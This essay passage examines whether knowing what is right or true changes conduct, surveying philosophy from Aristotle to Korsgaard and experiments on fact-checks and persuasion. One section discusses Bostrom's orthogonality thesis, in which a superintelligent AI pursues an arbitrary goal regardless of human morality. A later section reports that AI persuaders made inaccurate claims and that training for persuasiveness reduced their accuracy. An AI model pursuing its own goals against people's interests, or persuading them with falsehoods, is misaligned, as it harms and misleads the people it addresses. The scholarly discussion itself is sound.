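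This is close to Godwin's view that truth governs conduct while it is present to the mind, but Aristotle is more pessimistic about how easily people can keep it there. He also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to reform people by argument. Someone who pursues pleasure on principle might stop if persuaded that he was wrong, but someone who gives way against his principles is already convinced that he should stop. Aristotle quotes the proverb "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" If Aristotle's solution is right, such a person needs time and practice more than another argument.

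The account fits people who are drunk or furious better than people who are calm. The philosopher J. L. Austin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per person. He takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down, and remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

### Hume on reason and desire

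In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason cannot move anyone on its own. It only works out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt, and without some such desire the total would not lead him to act. Learning that one thing causes another also doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both. The impulse comes from desire, and reason only directs it. Hume infers that reason can't hold a desire back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He therefore rejects the idea that reason and passion fight for control of the will.

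Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with truth, because passions such as anger and thirst, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world and so can't be false. So he says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his own finger scratched is not going against reason. Truth can still affect a passion indirectly. If a man wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and a friend convinces him that it isn't, he stops wanting it. He will also give up a plan once he sees that it won't get him what he wants. Hume's theory therefore predicts that information will change conduct when it bears on something the person already cares about, and otherwise won't.

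According to Hume, people often say that reason restrained them because some desires, such as kindness to children and a general wish for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When these desires prevail over violent emotions, we call it strength of mind, but he says that nobody has it all the time. This is how he explains why "men often act knowingly against their interest." A small pleasure can defeat a greater good, which he compares to a well-placed one-pound weight raising a hundred pounds.

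Critics of the Humean view argue that a belief can produce a new desire. Suppose a woman becomes convinced that she ought to repay a stranger, and then wants to. A Humean will say that she already wanted to treat people fairly, while an opponent will say that the belief created the new desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, notes that many of Hume's opponents accept that a desire comes before every normal action, so neurological evidence of such desires doesn't settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about whether the desire has to come before the belief. A Humean can always suggest some earlier and more general desire, but this explains little unless there is other evidence that the woman had it.

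### Davidson's puzzle

In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare revived Socrates' conclusion with an argument about language. He held that someone who judges "I ought to do this" must accept the command "Let me do this", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to themselves carries it out if they can. He concluded that people who fail to act either were unable to act or did not really make the judgment. Hare thought that Medea, in the Greek myth, was unable to act on her judgment because she was helpless against her emotions. Others who fail to act, he thought, use "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning only that most people would say they ought to do it.

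There are certainly people of both kinds. But Hare called his claim that people who think they ought to do something will do it if they can analytic, or true by definition. That makes it as hard to test as Godwin's account of the drunkard.

Donald Davidson wanted to keep a close link between judgment and action without denying that people are sometimes weak-willed. His paper of 1970 sets out a puzzle that we can put as three claims, with *a* and *b* standing for two possible acts:

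1. If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes himself free to do either, then he will do *a* if he intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then he wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. People sometimes intentionally do *b* although they believe that they could do *a* and judge that *a* would be better, all things considered.

Each claim is plausible, but the first two seem to rule out the third. If judging *a* better than *b* makes someone want *a* more, and he does what he wants more, he will never choose *b*.

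Davidson's solution is to distinguish judging that *a* is better all things considered from judging outright that *a* is better. The first is a judgment that the reasons, taken together, favour *a*, and the second is a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hercule Poirot, who may notice that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, someone tempted by a cake judges that her reasons as a whole, including her health, favour leaving it. She then considers only how delicious it is, judges outright that eating it is best, and eats it. Since the first two claims are about outright judgments, all three can be true. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, the rule of acting on all the relevant reasons one has.

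Michael Bratman objected to Davidson's solution with the case of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson has to say that Sam has never judged outright that abstaining is better, but the only evidence for this in the story is that he is drinking. Davidson's solution therefore leaves him closer to Socrates than he intended, because it allows people to act against the balance of their reasons but never against a conclusion they have drawn.

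It is simpler to give up the second claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele holds that people can want something more or less strongly than their own evaluation of it warrants. For example, a reward that seems close can attract someone far more than they think it deserves. Michael Stocker adds that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are moved by what they value. On this view, Sam's description of himself can be accurate.

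Critics reply that if a desire can override Sam's judgment in this way, he seems to be acting under compulsion rather than freely. This is a serious worry about some addicts. But if Sam would put the bottle down as soon as his employer rang the doorbell, he is not helpless. Mele can explain cases like Sam's without claiming to know better than Sam what he thinks. His view also allows for what Malthus described, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

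Acting against one's judgment can also turn out well. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but fails to do it. Alison McIntyre uses the case to argue that weak-willed acts are not always irrational, and Nomy Arpaly says that a person's best judgment is "just another belief". Traditionalists answer that ignoring your own conclusion is bad reasoning even when the conclusion is wrong. They may be right, but Jim still benefited from Huck's failure to act on his convictions.

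### Holton and broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had misidentified weakness of will. He held that people are weak-willed when they too readily give up a *resolution*, an intention they formed to withstand a temptation they expected. Suppose someone decides on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy by then. She is weak-willed if she stays at home on Tuesday because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg that morning, since that is a good reason to change her plan.

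Either failure can occur without the other. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, describe a smoker who admits that it would be best to stop but never resolves to. She acts against her judgment, but on Holton's original view she isn't weak-willed. Conversely, if the runner persuades herself on Tuesday that rest would do her more good, she is acting on her judgment by the time she stays in. Godwin would be right about her at that moment, but her conviction on Monday still did not get her to run.

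Holton also claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", and Mele tested this with surveys. When he asked students to define the phrase, about 15% mentioned doing something one knew or believed one should not do, and only one student mentioned going against a decision. He then described Joe, who thinks it best to give up smoking on New Year's Eve but never quite decides to. In one survey, 80% agreed that Joe showed some weakness of will. When Mele reworded the statement to say that Joe showed none, only 58% disagreed, so the wording had a large effect. Joe may also have resolved to *make* the decision, in which case he did have a resolution to break.

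May and Holton ran their own experiments with stories that separated breaking a resolution from acting against one's judgment, and Holton partly withdrew his claim. They concluded that the ordinary idea of weakness of will has no strict definition. People apply it most readily when someone does both, and the morality of the act also affects their answers.

Holton's account is still useful, however we define weakness of will, because it shows how knowledge can affect conduct before temptation arrives. Someone who can't trust her judgment to hold on Tuesday can act on it on Monday by resolving not to reopen the question. But *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) describes Holton's resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the act and another to protect the first from a change of judgment, and objects that temptation could undermine the second just as easily. If so, people who keep their resolutions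 must also rely on something else, perhaps habit or a friend waiting for them at the park.

### How the same facts can produce opposite choices

The psychologist and psychiatrist George Ainslie explained many lapses by the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. In a common version of his idea, the present value of a reward is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. A larger k makes value fall faster as the delay grows.

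Suppose someone whose k is 1 per day can have either 50 now or 100 in three days. The 50 is worth 50/(1 + 0), or 50, and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 3), or 25, so she takes the 50. If she considers the same choice ten days earlier, the 50 is worth 50/(1 + 10), or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 13), or about 7.1, so she prefers the 100.

| Days until the 50 is available | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, three days later | Preference |
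|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

She learns nothing new in those ten days, since she knows both amounts and dates throughout, and her k stays the same. Her preference reverses because the last few days of waiting matter much more to her when they are close. If she took 30% off a reward's value for each day of delay, her preference would never reverse. Today the 100 would be worth about 34 to her, less than the 50. Ten days earlier, both values would be smaller by the same proportion, so she would still prefer the 50.

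A k of 1 per day is very steep, and most adults are far more patient about money. With a k of 0.01, the 100 in three days is worth about 97 today, and these two rewards produce no reversal. The formula implies only that some pairs of rewards will produce a reversal, not that everyone gives in to every temptation.

This resembles Socrates' claim that near pleasures look bigger than they are, but the woman has made no mistake that a better measurement would correct. Whether she acts against her judgment depends on what V stands for. If V is her opinion of which reward is better, then her opinion changes and she acts on it each time, as Godwin would expect. If V is the strength of her desire, she may still think the 100 better as she takes the 50, as Sam does with his wine. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

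A reformer faces much the same problem either way. Telling the chooser again that 100 is more than 50 would be pointless. Letting her commit ten days ahead, while she still prefers to wait, would be more useful, because the 50 would no longer be on offer when the day comes. Malthus's man who throws down his knife does something similar.

### Moral judgments and the amoralist

Moral judgments might motivate people in a way that judgments about money do not. *Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it, and *externalism* denies this. Internalism is a much weaker claim than Godwin's, because a stronger motive may override the one that comes with the judgment. It is consistent with internalism for a man to think it right to return a wallet, feel some urge to return it, and still keep it.

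The dispute matters to philosophers partly because three claims conflict. Moral judgments seem to be beliefs, they seem to motivate people necessarily, and if Hume is right, beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. At least one of these claims has to be false. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, explains that externalists reject the second and hold that a moral judgment moves people only if they have some relevant desire. Others reject Hume's theory and say that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. Another option is to deny that moral judgments are simply beliefs.

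Externalists point to the *amoralist*, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments while remaining utterly indifferent to them. Internalists often answer, as Hare did, that when an amoralist calls an act wrong, he is only reporting what other people call wrong. But an amoralist can argue carefully that most people are mistaken about which acts are wrong, and then he can hardly be repeating their opinion.

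Michael Smith defended a more cautious internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his version, someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, so weak-willed and depressed people are not counterexamples. To support this view, he asks why a good and strong-willed person's motives change so reliably when her judgment changes. In his example, a voter plans to vote for a libertarian party, but an argument convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats, and her motive changes accordingly.

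Smith argues that a rational person's motives follow her moral judgments. When a voter changes her mind about which party it is right to support, and her motives change too, an externalist seems to need to explain the change by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people. They care directly about justice or the welfare of their friends, and in his view someone who cared about these things only because they were "right" would be making a fetish of morality.

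Externalists reply that good people can have both kinds of desire. A father usually looks after his children because he loves them, but on a bad day the thought that he ought to may be all that gets him out of bed, and that isn't fetishistic. The wish to do right can also lead someone to care about a cause directly, as when a person volunteers out of duty and grows attached to the people she helps. This reply seems sufficient. Smith's argument also assumes a person who is *good* and strong-willed, so it can't show that a change of moral judgment would move anyone else.

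### Evidence from brain injury and psychopathy

Some philosophers have looked for real amoralists among people with brain injuries. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can make people amoralists. One well-known patient, EVR, lost jobs and went bankrupt after surgeons removed a tumour there, although he did well on tests of moral reasoning. Patients with this damage also often lack the normal change in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, when they look at disturbing pictures. Roskies concluded that they make ordinary moral judgments without the motivation that internalists say must come with them.

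Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that tests of this kind measure judgments about what someone should do in an imaginary situation. The tests do not show that a patient judges "I ought to do this now" when he has a real choice to make. These patients make poor decisions about money and work too, so their trouble may not be specific to morality. Smith can also argue that the injury made them practically irrational. This defends his version of internalism only if he can identify the irrationality without using the missing motivation as evidence.

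Psychopaths can harm people without apparent remorse, and philosophers have asked whether they know their actions are wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked inmates of British secure hospitals whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. Most people say yes about hitting someone and no about talking in class, but the psychopaths treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules. Internalists can take this as a sign that psychopaths don't fully grasp moral judgments, which would explain why the judgments don't motivate them.

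The inmates may instead have been trying to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list counted as wrong regardless of rules, so that condemning everything would gain them nothing. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. This counts against the idea that psychopaths cannot tell acts that are wrong regardless of rules from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. But an inmate can sort acts correctly by knowing what other people condemn, so an internalist may still deny that he *judges* them wrong. The evidence can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on a test for moral judgment that doesn't already depend on motivation.

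### Must a rational agent care about what is right?

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could move people to act. He called the moral motive respect for the moral law. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Kant regarded respect as a feeling that comes from reason, and scholars disagree about whether the feeling helps motivate people. If reason can produce its own motive, Hume was wrong that every motive must come from an earlier desire.

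Christine Korsgaard gives a modern Kantian argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons to act. They find these reasons in how they think of themselves, for instance as a parent or a doctor. They can question any of these roles, but they can't stop being creatures who need reasons in order to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value the capacity to act for reasons in themselves, and therefore in others. Someone who treats other people as mere tools is therefore at odds with what gives his own choices their value.

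The step from oneself to others is the hardest to accept. In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen described a Mafioso whose idea of himself gives him strict obligations, none of them to his victims. Korsgaard answers that reasons are shared by nature, as the meanings of words are, so the Mafioso's reasons can't be his alone. But he can understand his victims' reasons for wanting to live and still not adopt them as his own. If he is making a mistake, he can plan a murder competently without noticing it.

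Bernard Williams took a position closer to Hume's. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from what he already cares about. Williams allowed deliberation to include imagination, so a man who is cruel to his wife might come to care about her feelings by picturing them vividly. But if no sound deliberation would bring him to care, we can call him cruel and selfish but we can't show that he is irrational. Korsgaard had pointed out in 1986 that this doesn't refute Kant, because people might be able to reach some moral conclusions whatever they start out caring about. That is true, but Kantians still have to show how people could reach them.

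The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the question to artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If he is right, a very intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its final goal. It might know everything that people believe about morality and use this knowledge only to predict what they will do.

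The thesis fits Hume's theory well, but Bostrom says it doesn't depend on that theory. Even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever that understanding requires. A Kantian can accept this and say that such a machine isn't fully rational. Bostrom and the Kantian would then disagree about the word "rational" but agree that the machine would keep making paperclips.

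Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) replied in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the argument from the orthogonality thesis to the claim that AI could destroy humanity relies on two ideas of intelligence. The thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. But the argument also assumes a machine with general intelligence, able to outdo people at every mental task. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and a machine that could do the same might reconsider its goal of making paperclips.

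This is a fair challenge to anyone who moves between the two meanings without noticing, but it doesn't show that the machine would reach a better goal. Someone who asks whether his goals are worth having has to judge them by some standard, and if the machine's only standard is the number of paperclips, its goal will meet that standard very well. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need an argument that reflection leads every sufficiently intelligent agent to the same values. Korsgaard tried to provide much the same argument for human beings.

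## When people accept a correction or an argument, do their choices follow?

Researchers who study political fact-checks measure what people believe separately from whom they support, so they can see whether people who change their beliefs also change their choices. But they hardly ever observe how people vote. They mostly rely on measures that aren't conduct, such as how likely people say they are to vote for a politician or how much they like him.

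### Believing the correction and keeping the candidate

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, report two experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, about 4,200 people each read one of five articles. One was about birdwatching. Another summarised Donald Trump's convention speech, which suggested that crime was rising. A third added FBI figures showing a long decline in crime. The remaining two also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures, and in one of these articles he also said that the FBI couldn't be trusted.

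The participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a larger increase. In the sample from the polling firm Morning Consult, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 after reading his claims alone and 3.31 when the article included the FBI figures. Manafort's objections weakened the correction but didn't cancel it: supporters who read them averaged 3.62 or 3.65. Supporters who read the fact-check rated how much they liked Trump only 0.10 lower on another five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

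These supporters rated the article as less fair when it contained the fact-check, and they trusted federal crime statistics less than supporters who had read only Trump's claims did. Yet their estimates moved towards those statistics. Some may have been repeating what they had just read.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to watch the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton, and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Everyone read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read a correction, which said that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. The correction lowered Trump supporters' estimates of unemployment by 0.54 on a five-point scale, and Clinton supporters' by 0.34. Five days later, the Trump supporters who had read the correction were less likely than those who hadn't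 to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, had found much the same a year earlier, when Trump was one of many candidates for the Republican nomination. They showed 1,776 Americans four true statements he had made and four false ones, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10, read an explanation of why it was true or false, and rated it again, either immediately or a week later. Trump's Republican supporters believed the false statements less after the corrections but hardly changed their feelings about him or their intention to vote for him. Those who changed their beliefs most were no more likely than the others to feel less favourably towards him.

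After a week, people of all political loyalties had partly returned to believing the false statements and partly forgotten that the true ones were true. So even if corrected beliefs did affect people's choices, a correction in June might have lost much of its effect by an election in November.

### How much a belief weighs in a choice

A belief can change a great deal without much affecting a choice if the choice hardly depends on it. As a rough approximation,

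change in support ≈ change in belief × weight of the belief

where the weight is how far a person's support moves when the belief moves by one point and everything else stays the same.

Suppose that, on 100-point scales, a voter rates the crime problem at 80 and her support for a candidate at 70, and that each point on her crime rating adds 0.2 points to her support. A fact-check convinces her that the crime problem is only a 60. Her support falls by 20 × 0.2, or 4 points, to 66. If she votes for the candidate whenever her support is above 50, she still votes for him. Another voter, whose views on crime affect her support equally and change by the same amount, would drop from 52 to 48 and no longer vote for him. A correction that everyone accepts may therefore change only the votes of people whose support was already close to the cutoff.

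The first experiment by Nyhan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the weight. The fact-check lowered the crime beliefs of Trump's supporters by 0.86 and their liking for him by 0.10, which gives a weight of about 0.12. But the data fit any weight from slightly below zero to about 0.4, so the finding that support did not measurably change doesn't show that the belief had no effect. The estimate also assumes that the fact-check affected support only by changing beliefs about crime. It might also have made Trump look dishonest, or annoyed his supporters into defending him.

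The weight also helps explain why Hume expected information to change conduct only when it bears on something a person already cares about. A voter who backs Trump for his promises on taxes or judges has little reason to desert him on learning that crime has fallen. He isn't acting against his own judgment, so Godwin could easily accept his behaviour. To find a case of the kind Malthus described, the researchers would have had to ask Trump's supporters whether they now thought they *ought* to vote for someone else, and find some who said yes but voted for him anyway.

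The experiments count against a hope that Godwin encouraged in reformers, that replacing people's errors with truths will change their choices. A correction can do this only if the choice depends on the error. *Is Resistance Futile?*, a review of fact-checking research by Szewach, Reifler and Oscarsson, finds that corrections improve factual beliefs more than early studies suggested, but that evidence of any further effect on preferences or behaviour is still limited.

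### A correction that draws attention to the issue

An experiment in France suggests that a message may change the weight, which the simple product treats as fixed. In March 2017, a month before the first round of the presidential election, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 people in five regions where the far right was strong (*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, 2020). They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group read nothing. Another read statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, such as her remark that 99% of the refugees in pictures she had seen were men. A third read her statements followed by official figures, which put the share of men among migrants crossing the Mediterranean at 58%. The fourth read only the official figures.

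The table adds the estimated effect of each text to the average for people who read nothing.

| What people read | Gave the correct share of men | Thought refugees came for economic reasons | Intended to vote for Le Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 32% | 37% |
| Le Pen's statements | 13% | 45% | 42% |
| Her statements and the official figures | 47% | 39% | 42% |
| The official figures alone | 60% | 34% | 40% |

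The fact-check taught people the figures very effectively, but it removed only about half of Le Pen's effect on their beliefs about why refugees came, and none of her effect on voting intentions. Readers could evidently reject her number and still partly accept her argument that men who leave their families behind must be looking for money, not safety.

Barrera and colleagues think part of the explanation is salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Any text about immigration, true or false, reminds voters of a subject on which Le Pen had a clear position. In the earlier example, the correction lowers the voter's worry from 80 to 60, but thinking about the subject raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.3. The contribution of her worry to her support for the candidate rises from 16 points (80 × 0.2) to 18 points (60 × 0.3), so she supports the candidate slightly more even though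 she is better informed.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Among people who had overestimated immigrant unemployment, reading the official figures alone raised the intention to vote for Le Pen by about 5 points, although the text never mentioned her. But that estimate is imprecise, and across the whole sample the figures alone had no statistically significant effect. The increases produced by Le Pen's statements are also significant only when the analysis controls for people's 2012 votes. Her statements may also have helped her by making her sound more moderate than her father, the party's previous leader. The evidence that people learned the figures is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why their votes didn't follow.

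The researchers also ran a small test with real money, in which participants decided how much of 10 euros to give to another participant chosen at random, and then how much to give to someone who intended to vote for Le Pen. People who had read her statements without a correction were less likely than the control group to give to the first person and nothing to the second. So her statements affected what some people did with money as well as their survey answers. The experiment was too small to tell whether the fact-check changed this effect.

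### When support does fall

Swire and colleagues showed people as many true statements by Trump as false ones, so the confirmations may have repaired the damage that the corrections did to his reputation. Aird, Ecker and colleagues tested this in *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018), with 370 participants in Australia and statements by the leaders of the two main parties, Bill Shorten and Malcolm Turnbull. All participants read fact-checks of four false statements. Half also read fact-checks of four true statements, while the other half read a fact-check of only one.

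Support for the politician didn't change among people who saw a balanced set of true and false statements, but it fell among those who saw mostly false ones, even when the politician was from their own side. In that group, warmth towards the politician fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the sample, people who lost more belief in the false statements tended to lose more support for the politician (*r* = 0.35).

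These Australians probably didn't care much about the individual facts, such as whether nine in ten Australians spent more than 90 minutes a day travelling to and from work, as Shorten had falsely claimed. They were probably influenced by a more general belief that the politician often gets things wrong. Aird and colleagues found that people who thought a politician less accurate also liked him less, and that people who liked him less were less willing to vote for him. One correction barely changes that belief, and corrections matched by an equal number of confirmations may not change it at all. If so, the Australian and American voters might differ more in how much they expect of their politicians than in how they respond to facts.

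Americans reacted much less than Australians. In a follow-up study in the United States with statements by Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, feelings towards the two men fell from 0.45 to 0.43 when most of the statements were false. Swire-Thompson calls the effect extremely small in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*. Aird and colleagues suggest that American politics is more polarised, and that many people already disliked the opposing politician so much that their feelings had little room to fall. They also point out that the Australian politicians' errors were minor compared with some of Trump's, which makes the stronger Australian reaction more surprising.

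*Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023) reports two British experiments, with 470 participants in all, that used statements by four members of parliament, two from each main party. After the fact-checks, people were less willing to vote for politicians from the party they supported, whether half of a politician's statements were false or four out of five were. This complicates the idea that the balance of true and false statements is what matters. The researchers suggest that British voters may expect politicians to be right more than half the time, so even a balanced record disappoints them.

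That may be so, but the researchers assigned the mixture of statements at random, and it made no difference. They measured the fall in support by comparing the same people before and after, without a group that read no fact-checks, so some of the fall could come from answering the same questions twice. How well known the politicians were may matter too. Backbenchers such as Jess Phillips and Nick Boles were far less familiar than Trump was in 2016, and four errors are a larger share of what a voter knows about someone she has barely heard of. Nyhan and colleagues also expect fact-checks to have more effect on lesser-known candidates.

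### Vaccine myths

The decision to vaccinate seems to depend on fewer beliefs than a vote does, but two American experiments did not find that correcting a belief about a vaccine's dangers had more effect on people's choices. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) gave parents information refuting the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Fewer parents believed the claim afterwards, but those who had been most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child.

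Nyhan and Reifler (2015) found the same pattern in *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?* Correcting the mistaken belief that the flu vaccine can give people flu reduced that belief, but it also reduced the intention to be vaccinated among people who were very worried about side effects. One possible reason is that people who lose one objection look for others. A mother who can no longer cite autism as a reason not to vaccinate may think harder about fevers or drug companies, and give these worries more weight than before.

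Haglin (2017) repeated the flu experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* and did not find the drop in intentions. The original drop was also found in subgroups of worried people, which makes a chance result more likely. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence that corrections generally turn people against vaccination, but they still show that people can give up a myth without becoming keener on the vaccine. Both measured intentions, not whether people got vaccinated. Pooled results from many trials are needed to tell whether vaccination information works on average.

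### A patient and well-informed persuader

Godwin could fairly object that none of these experiments tested the patient explanation he had in mind. Readers got a few sentences of official statistics, and nobody answered their objections. A language model can draw on a great deal of information to explain a point patiently and answer whatever objections a person raises.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's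 claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

This is good evidence for part of what Godwin said. Many people who hold on to an error after a general rebuttal will partly give it up when someone addresses their actual reasons. The result doesn't seem to depend on awe of computers, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar reduction when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But the average belief fell by only 20%, so even accurate evidence from a patient speaker left most of it in place.

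The experiment also did not measure conduct. Participants said they were more willing to argue with other believers in the theory, which is an intention. Many conspiracy theories have little bearing on what a person does, so someone who changes his mind about the moon landings will probably behave much as before.

Larger studies in 2025 moved from conspiracy theories to politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for candidates before national elections. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. These are changes in stated preference, not votes, but they are larger than any the single fact-checks of 2016 produced. Unlike a fact-check,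 which is limited to correcting what a politician said, a conversation lets the persuader learn what a voter cares about, such as hospital bills, and address it.

The success of these persuaders is also a problem for Godwin because it did not depend entirely on truth. The models in the study by Lin and colleagues made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They measured agreement with political statements, and about two-fifths of the initial effect remained after a month. Godwin held that truth wins when the speaker supplies adequate evidence for it, but listeners who can't check the claims offered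 as evidence may find false ones as convincing as true ones.

Donations come closer to conduct than any of these measures. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations. So talking with an AI system can change what people do, at least when the act is a single payment.

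The comparison with canvassers does not show how many listeners act. If canvassers persuaded 2 people in every 100 to give who otherwise would not have, a persuader three times as effective would persuade 6, and the conversation would not change whether the other 94 gave. A donation also does not show why someone gave. The donor may have learned something true about the charity, felt guilty, or liked the way the system talked to her.

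## When does information change what people do?

Most experiments on political corrections measure only what people believe or intend. Researchers in public health, environmental policy and economics more often also record what people do. Others have averaged their results across different kinds of behaviour and found that giving people information usually changes their conduct very little. But a few lessons have changed what people did about sex, school and drinking water, and comparing them with lessons that failed gives some idea of when teaching people a fact will change what they do.

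### How much teaching changes behaviour on average

The broadest average comes from the 2024 review by Albarracín and colleagues, which combines meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis combines many studies of one question into a single estimate. Some report how closely people's behaviour goes with something about them or their surroundings, such as their knowledge or income. Others report what happened when a programme tried to change one of these things. Albarracín and colleagues sorted the programmes by what each tried to change, into eight groups concerning individuals and eight concerning their surroundings, and averaged the results in each group as an odds ratio.

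The table gives half of the groups. Its last column applies each odds ratio to a behaviour that 50% of people would perform without the programme.

| What the programme tries to change | Example | Average odds ratio | A 50% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Teaching climate change in schools | 1.11 | 53% |
| Beliefs | Telling pupils that ability can grow | 1.43 | 59% |
| Behavioural skills | Practising how to refuse a drink | 1.99 | 67% |
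| Habits | Training people to resist tempting food | 2.65 | 73% |
| Legal and administrative sanctions | Making vaccination compulsory | 0.80 | 44% |
| Material incentives | Paying people to get vaccinated | 2.47 | 71% |
| Social support | Setting up exercise groups | 2.53 | 72% |
| Access | Opening vaccination sites nearby | 4.89 | 83% |

Knowledge has the smallest effect of the individual targets, and access has the largest of the social ones. Sanctions have even less effect than knowledge on average, contrary to Malthus's view that punishment restrains people whom argument cannot. But results vary considerably, and the review also cites small to medium effects for deterrence programmes and the success of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in many places.

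Most individual findings on knowledge are as weak as the average. People who know more about HIV are hardly more likely to use condoms (*r* = 0.06). If half of a population knew the facts and half used condoms, this correlation would mean that 53% of the informed and 47% of the uninformed used them. The correlations are somewhat higher between knowledge about recycling and recycling (0.20), and between knowledge about climate change and adapting to it (0.14).

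Educational programmes do no better. Educating people about climate change has an effect of *d* = 0.09 on what they do to limit it. The odds ratio for getting vaccinated is 1.04 for providing information about vaccines and 0.94 for correcting misinformation about them, so neither raises vaccination. Both vaccine figures come from an analysis that was unpublished when the review appeared, so they deserve slightly less weight than the rest.

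Financial literacy, meaning what people know about money, correlates with sensible financial behaviour at *r* = 0.29, but the correlation drops to 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour later than the literacy. One likely reason is that saving money can lead people to learn about it, as well as the other way round. Some of the drop may also occur because almost anything predicts behaviour less well as time passes. Neither figure measures the effect of a course in personal finance, but the lower one gives less reason to expect a large effect.

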